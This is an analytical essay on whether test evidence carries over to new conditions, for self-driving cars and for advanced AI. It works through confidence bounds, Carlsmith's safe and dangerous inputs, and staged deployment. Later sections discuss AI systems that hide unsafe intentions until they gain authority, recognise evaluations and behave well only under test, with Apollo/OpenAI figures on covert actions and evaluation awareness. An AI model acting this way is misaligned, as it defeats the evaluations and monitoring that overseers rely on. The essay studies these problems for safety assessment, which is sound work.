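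Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion follows if "show" means "guarantee". But that is already the third step of the sceptical argument, and it holds whether or not the process is ergodic. Being non-ergodic doesn't by itself make a process unpredictable, since anyone who knows the rule of the gamble can calculate both averages in advance. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is much simpler than real complex systems, which they think nobody can model adequately. Their argument depends on that further premise, and the fact that a benchmark is static doesn't establish it.

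Even if some conditions cannot be tested before use, passing shift tests can still show that a learner generalises, in the sense of giving evidence for it. A shift test is a static benchmark whose distribution differs from the training distribution, so a learner that passes copes with at least that shift. A change in distribution also does not always raise the error. For example, it may not do so if a new hospital's cases are a mixture of those from hospitals where the classifier did well.

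Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail evaluations that use held-out, continually renewed data and are hard to optimise for. If failing such evaluations would support their view, passing them must count against it to some degree. They accept that flawed benchmarks weaken the case for general intelligence in machines but give no reason to think it impossible.

### Grounds for expecting the same mechanism

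People often extrapolate successfully. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, when the Sun, Moon and Earth will be in arrangements that nobody has observed. Besides having records of many past eclipses, they know why eclipses happen and have good reason to think that gravity will keep working as it does.

Engineers need similar reasons when they reuse a system's safety record in a new setting. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, set out several. In one of their cases, an evaluator tests a system in an environment A that she has made more stressful than the environment B where people will use it. Let *q_i* be the probability that the system fails on a demand of type *i*, and let *a_i* and *b_i* be the shares of such demands in A and B. The overall failure probabilities are

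*X_A* = Σ *a_i* *q_i* and *X_B* = Σ *b_i* *q_i*

If each *q_i* is the same in both environments, and the types that cause more failures are more common in A, then *X_B* is no larger than *X_A*. The evaluator doesn't need to know any of the *q_i*.

Suppose a self-driving car fails in one in 1,000 difficult scenarios and one in 100,000 easy ones. If difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, the failure rate is about 15 per 100,000 scenarios in winter and 10 in summer. But suppose large groups of cyclists appear only in summer, make up 1% of scenarios, and cause a failure one time in ten. The summer rate is then more than seven times the winter rate. An evaluator who left these groups off her list of scenario types would wrongly conclude that the car fails less often in summer, even if her statistics on difficult scenarios were accurate.

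The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance software, for example, included code that had worked on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster, so the same code received a larger number than it ever had on Ariane 4. The number was too large for the space the program allowed for it, and the rocket destroyed itself on its first flight in 1996.

Salako and colleagues describe adding an independent safety monitor that can trigger a protective action. In principle, the modified system fails only where the old one would also have failed, so its failure rate can't be higher. Retraining a neural network gives no such assurance, because it may fix some errors and introduce others.

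### Confidence from past safe operation

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how far a clean record can extend confidence when conditions stay the *same*. They make four assumptions:

- Each demand, such as a trip, carries the same probability of a mishap, independently of the others.
- Neither the system nor the way people use it changes.
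- The system has had no mishaps so far.
- Before operation began, the assessor had good grounds for giving some probability *P* to the system's having no fault that could cause a mishap.

They assume nothing about how bad a fault would be if there is one, and instead take the most pessimistic possibility. Let *u* be the probability that a faulty system would have come through its past operation without a mishap, and let *k* be the amount of future operation divided by the amount of past operation. For long records, the probability of no mishap in that future operation is at least the smallest value, over all *u* from 0 to 1, of

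(*P* + (1 − *P*)*u*^(*k*+1)) / (*P* + (1 − *P*)*u*)

With *P* at 90% and *k* at 5, the result is 94%. The worst case is a fault that had a 69% chance of staying hidden so far and has a 16% chance of staying hidden for a further period five times as long. After the clean record, the probability that the system has no fault is about 93%, and the probability that it has a fault that stays hidden through the further period adds another 1%.

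Most of the 94% therefore comes from the initial belief. If *P* is 50%, the guarantee for the same record is 65%, and if *P* is zero, the guarantee is zero, however long the record. Bishop and colleagues point out that if assessors want assurance for much more operation than they have observed, they have to rely mostly on their earlier confidence. A 95% guarantee for a hundred times the past operation requires *P* to be about 95% already.

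They think these assumptions could hold for a self-moving crane in a factory, but not for long on public roads, where cars and traffic keep changing. They warn against using summer operation to predict safety in winter.

### When the conditions change

For changed conditions, the assessor needs an additional belief. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider the easier direction, in which a self-driving car with a clean record in autumn and winter moves on to spring and summer in the same city. In their example, the assessor starts with three beliefs:

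- She is 80% confident that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 winter scenarios.
- She has the same confidence about summer scenarios.
- She is 90% confident that the summer failure rate is no worse than the winter one. Her reason is that adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

She wants to know how confident she can be that the summer failure rate is at most one in 1,000. Write *x_A* and *x_B* for the unknown winter and summer failure rates. After *n_A* winter and *n_B* summer scenarios without a failure, Bayes' rule weights each possible pair of rates by the probability that it would have produced that record:

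(1 − *x_A*)^*n_A* (1 − *x_B*)^*n_B*

Her confidence is the share of the total weight on pairs with *x_B* at or below one in 1,000. Many distributions of belief fit her three statements, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence. We worked out that distribution for 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios as follows.

| Initial belief | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate | Chance of the clean record |
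|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 89% |
| 10% | Always fails | 1 in 10,000 | 0% |
| 10% | Never fails | Just above 1 in 1,000 | 82% |
| 10% | Just above 1 in 1,000 | Just above 1 in 1,000 | 30% |

The claim about summer is true in the first two rows, which together have 84.7% of the weight after the clean record. The 200 summer scenarios alone would give 82.7%, so a thousand winter scenarios add only two percentage points.

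The third row shows why they add so little. Its car never fails in winter but is too dangerous in summer, so no winter record can count against it. Only the summer tests and the assessor's 90% belief that summer is no worse than winter keep its probability down. If she were certain of that, the third row would disappear and the same tests would give a guarantee of 92%. If she were only 80% confident of it, they would give 76%, which is less than the 80% she started with. A longer winter record doesn't solve this. With her belief at 90%, the guarantee after 10,000 clean winter scenarios is also about 76%, because a record that long is more likely from a car that never fails in winter than from one that fails once in 10,000 scenarios.

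Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report higher guarantees for this example, 84.4% without the winter record and 89.9% with it, but omit the proof. The distribution in the table meets every constraint they list, so 89.9% can't be the minimum under those constraints. They are still right that old evidence helps when the assessor is confident enough in the link.

A small doubt about the link can also outweigh everything else. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a safety claim that is true with probability *p*. If it is true, the chance of an accident on each demand is at most *q_L*, and if it is false, at most *q_H*. The chance of an accident on the next demand is then at most

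*p* *q_L* + (1 − *p*) *q_H*

In their example, engineers are 99% confident that the probability of an accident is at most one in a billion, but it could be one in 1,000 if they are wrong. The bound is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the rate they claimed. Almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt, so reducing *q_L* further would barely lower the bound. If more passes on familiar shifts only strengthen the claim about those shifts, they have the same limitation. The evaluator has to reduce her doubt that the new conditions are like the old ones, or limit the damage if they aren't.

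### From safe inputs to dangerous ones

In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Joe Carlsmith describes a version of this problem for advanced AI systems. He separates safe inputs, where a system has no real chance of escaping human control, from dangerous inputs, where it does. Developers can let a system fail on safe inputs, find out why and correct it, but a single failure on a dangerous input might be irreversible. Good behaviour therefore has to carry over from safe inputs to dangerous ones on the first attempt.

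A company has a similar problem when it promotes a clerk who handles petty cash to a post where he controls its reserves. An honest clerk and a patient thief would both have perfect records with the petty cash. The company can't tell them apart by auditing more petty cash, because the thief is waiting to steal until he controls the reserves.

Carlsmith proposes four steps. Developers first get the system to follow instructions on safe inputs, and check accurately that it does. Next, they make sure it isn't faking this behaviour to mislead them about what it would do elsewhere. They then study how behaviour generalises across many kinds of safe input, until they understand it well enough to be justifiably confident about dangerous inputs. Finally, they give the system instructions that rule out the harmful behaviour.

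The third step is to look for reasons to expect the same mechanism to operate on dangerous inputs. Developers could train a system on some safe inputs and test it on others that differ from them in the ways dangerous inputs would, for example by giving it more authority or less supervision. If they can predict the results of many such experiments, they have some reason to trust their predictions about dangerous inputs. But all of these experiments use only safe inputs for both training and testing. Developers would still have to infer whether a real opportunity to escape control would change the system's behaviour, and that inference is weak unless the second step has succeeded.

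### When the learner can recognise a test

A learner that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in tests. In visual question answering, developers built methods that used a question's presence in the test set as a clue to the right answer. A learner that recognises tests finds this kind of clue without the developers' help.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). In one experimental training run, the rate at which the model showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they found evidence that recognising an evaluation makes covert actions less likely, so they could not rule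 out that recognition accounted for part of the improvement.

A learner's ability to recognise tests can weaken the evidence from a series of passes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trustworthy learner passes each test 99% of the time, while an untrustworthy one always passes when it recognises the test and passes half the time when it doesn't. Ten independent passes then multiply the odds that the learner is trustworthy by about 760 if an untrustworthy learner would recognise 2% of tests, by about 140 if it would recognise 20.6%, and by only 1.5 if it would recognise 90%.

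The measured rates of test awareness can't be used directly in this calculation. Researchers detect awareness mainly from a model's written reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there. A model that recognises a test may also behave the same way in real use. A high rate of awareness therefore makes a pass weaker evidence, but it doesn't show that the learner is untrustworthy.

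The same-shift claim may also fail if the learner can recognise when it is being tested. The learner's score may hold on any number of new items that look like a test, but not on real requests of the same kind. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, for instance by basing them on records of actual use. This is harder for dangerous inputs, because a test that offers only a pretend opportunity to do serious harm must differ in some way from the real situation.

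### Graded deployment, monitoring and internal evidence

Developers can release a learner in stages, first to a few users or with little authority, and extend its use after seeing the results. Each stage provides evidence from real conditions that the earlier tests lacked.

Bishop and colleagues calculate how fast such an expansion can go. If *k* is 5 and the number of vehicles stays constant, two months without a mishap support the required confidence for the next ten. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, the total amount of operation grows with the square of time, and the period of support is only

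(√(*k* + 1) − 1) × the time so far

The supported period is about 1.45 times the time so far, so a year of safe operation supports roughly another year and a half. If the factory doubles its production after five years, the supported period drops from 7.2 years to 5.8, because the larger fleet reaches the same amount of operation sooner. A developer who wants to keep the risk constant can slow the expansion accordingly.

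These figures still assume that later vehicles meet the same conditions as earlier ones. If each stage also changes the conditions, the developer has to believe each time that the next stage is no worse. If the developer is 95% confident of this at each of ten stages, and the doubts are independent, the confidence that none of the ten is worse is only about 60%. Small stages help if the developer collects enough results at each one to replace the belief with evidence before starting the next. They help less if performance collapses suddenly, as it did for some networks when the noise on handwritten digits rose by one level, or if a learner behaves well until it has enough authority to do serious harm.

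Monitoring in use can detect failures that nobody anticipated, including near misses that cause no damage. It offers protection when people can notice a failure and stop it before the harm spreads. A clean monitoring record is also further evidence, but only about the conditions that have occurred so far and the failures the monitor can detect. Acting on a warning may be difficult, though. Bishop and colleagues caution that repairs to a machine-learning system may make its failure rate rise and fall without lasting improvement.

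The third reply relies on evidence about the learner's internal workings. If researchers could identify the process that produces a learner's good behaviour and show that it doesn't depend on being in a test, they would have grounds for extrapolation that behaviour alone can't provide. Engineers already do this with simple devices. Bishop and colleagues suggest that a safety monitor which brakes when a fixed obstacle approaches too quickly might be simple enough, in a controlled setting, for thorough checking to justify a high initial probability that it has no fault. A large neural network is far harder to check. Methods for examining one can also be wrong, and researchers can confirm them only on inputs where they can find out the truth, which again are mostly the safe ones. Internal evidence is still useful if its errors are largely independent of the errors in behavioural tests, because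 a learner that passes every test by recognising it would then also have to appear trustworthy when researchers examine its internal workings.
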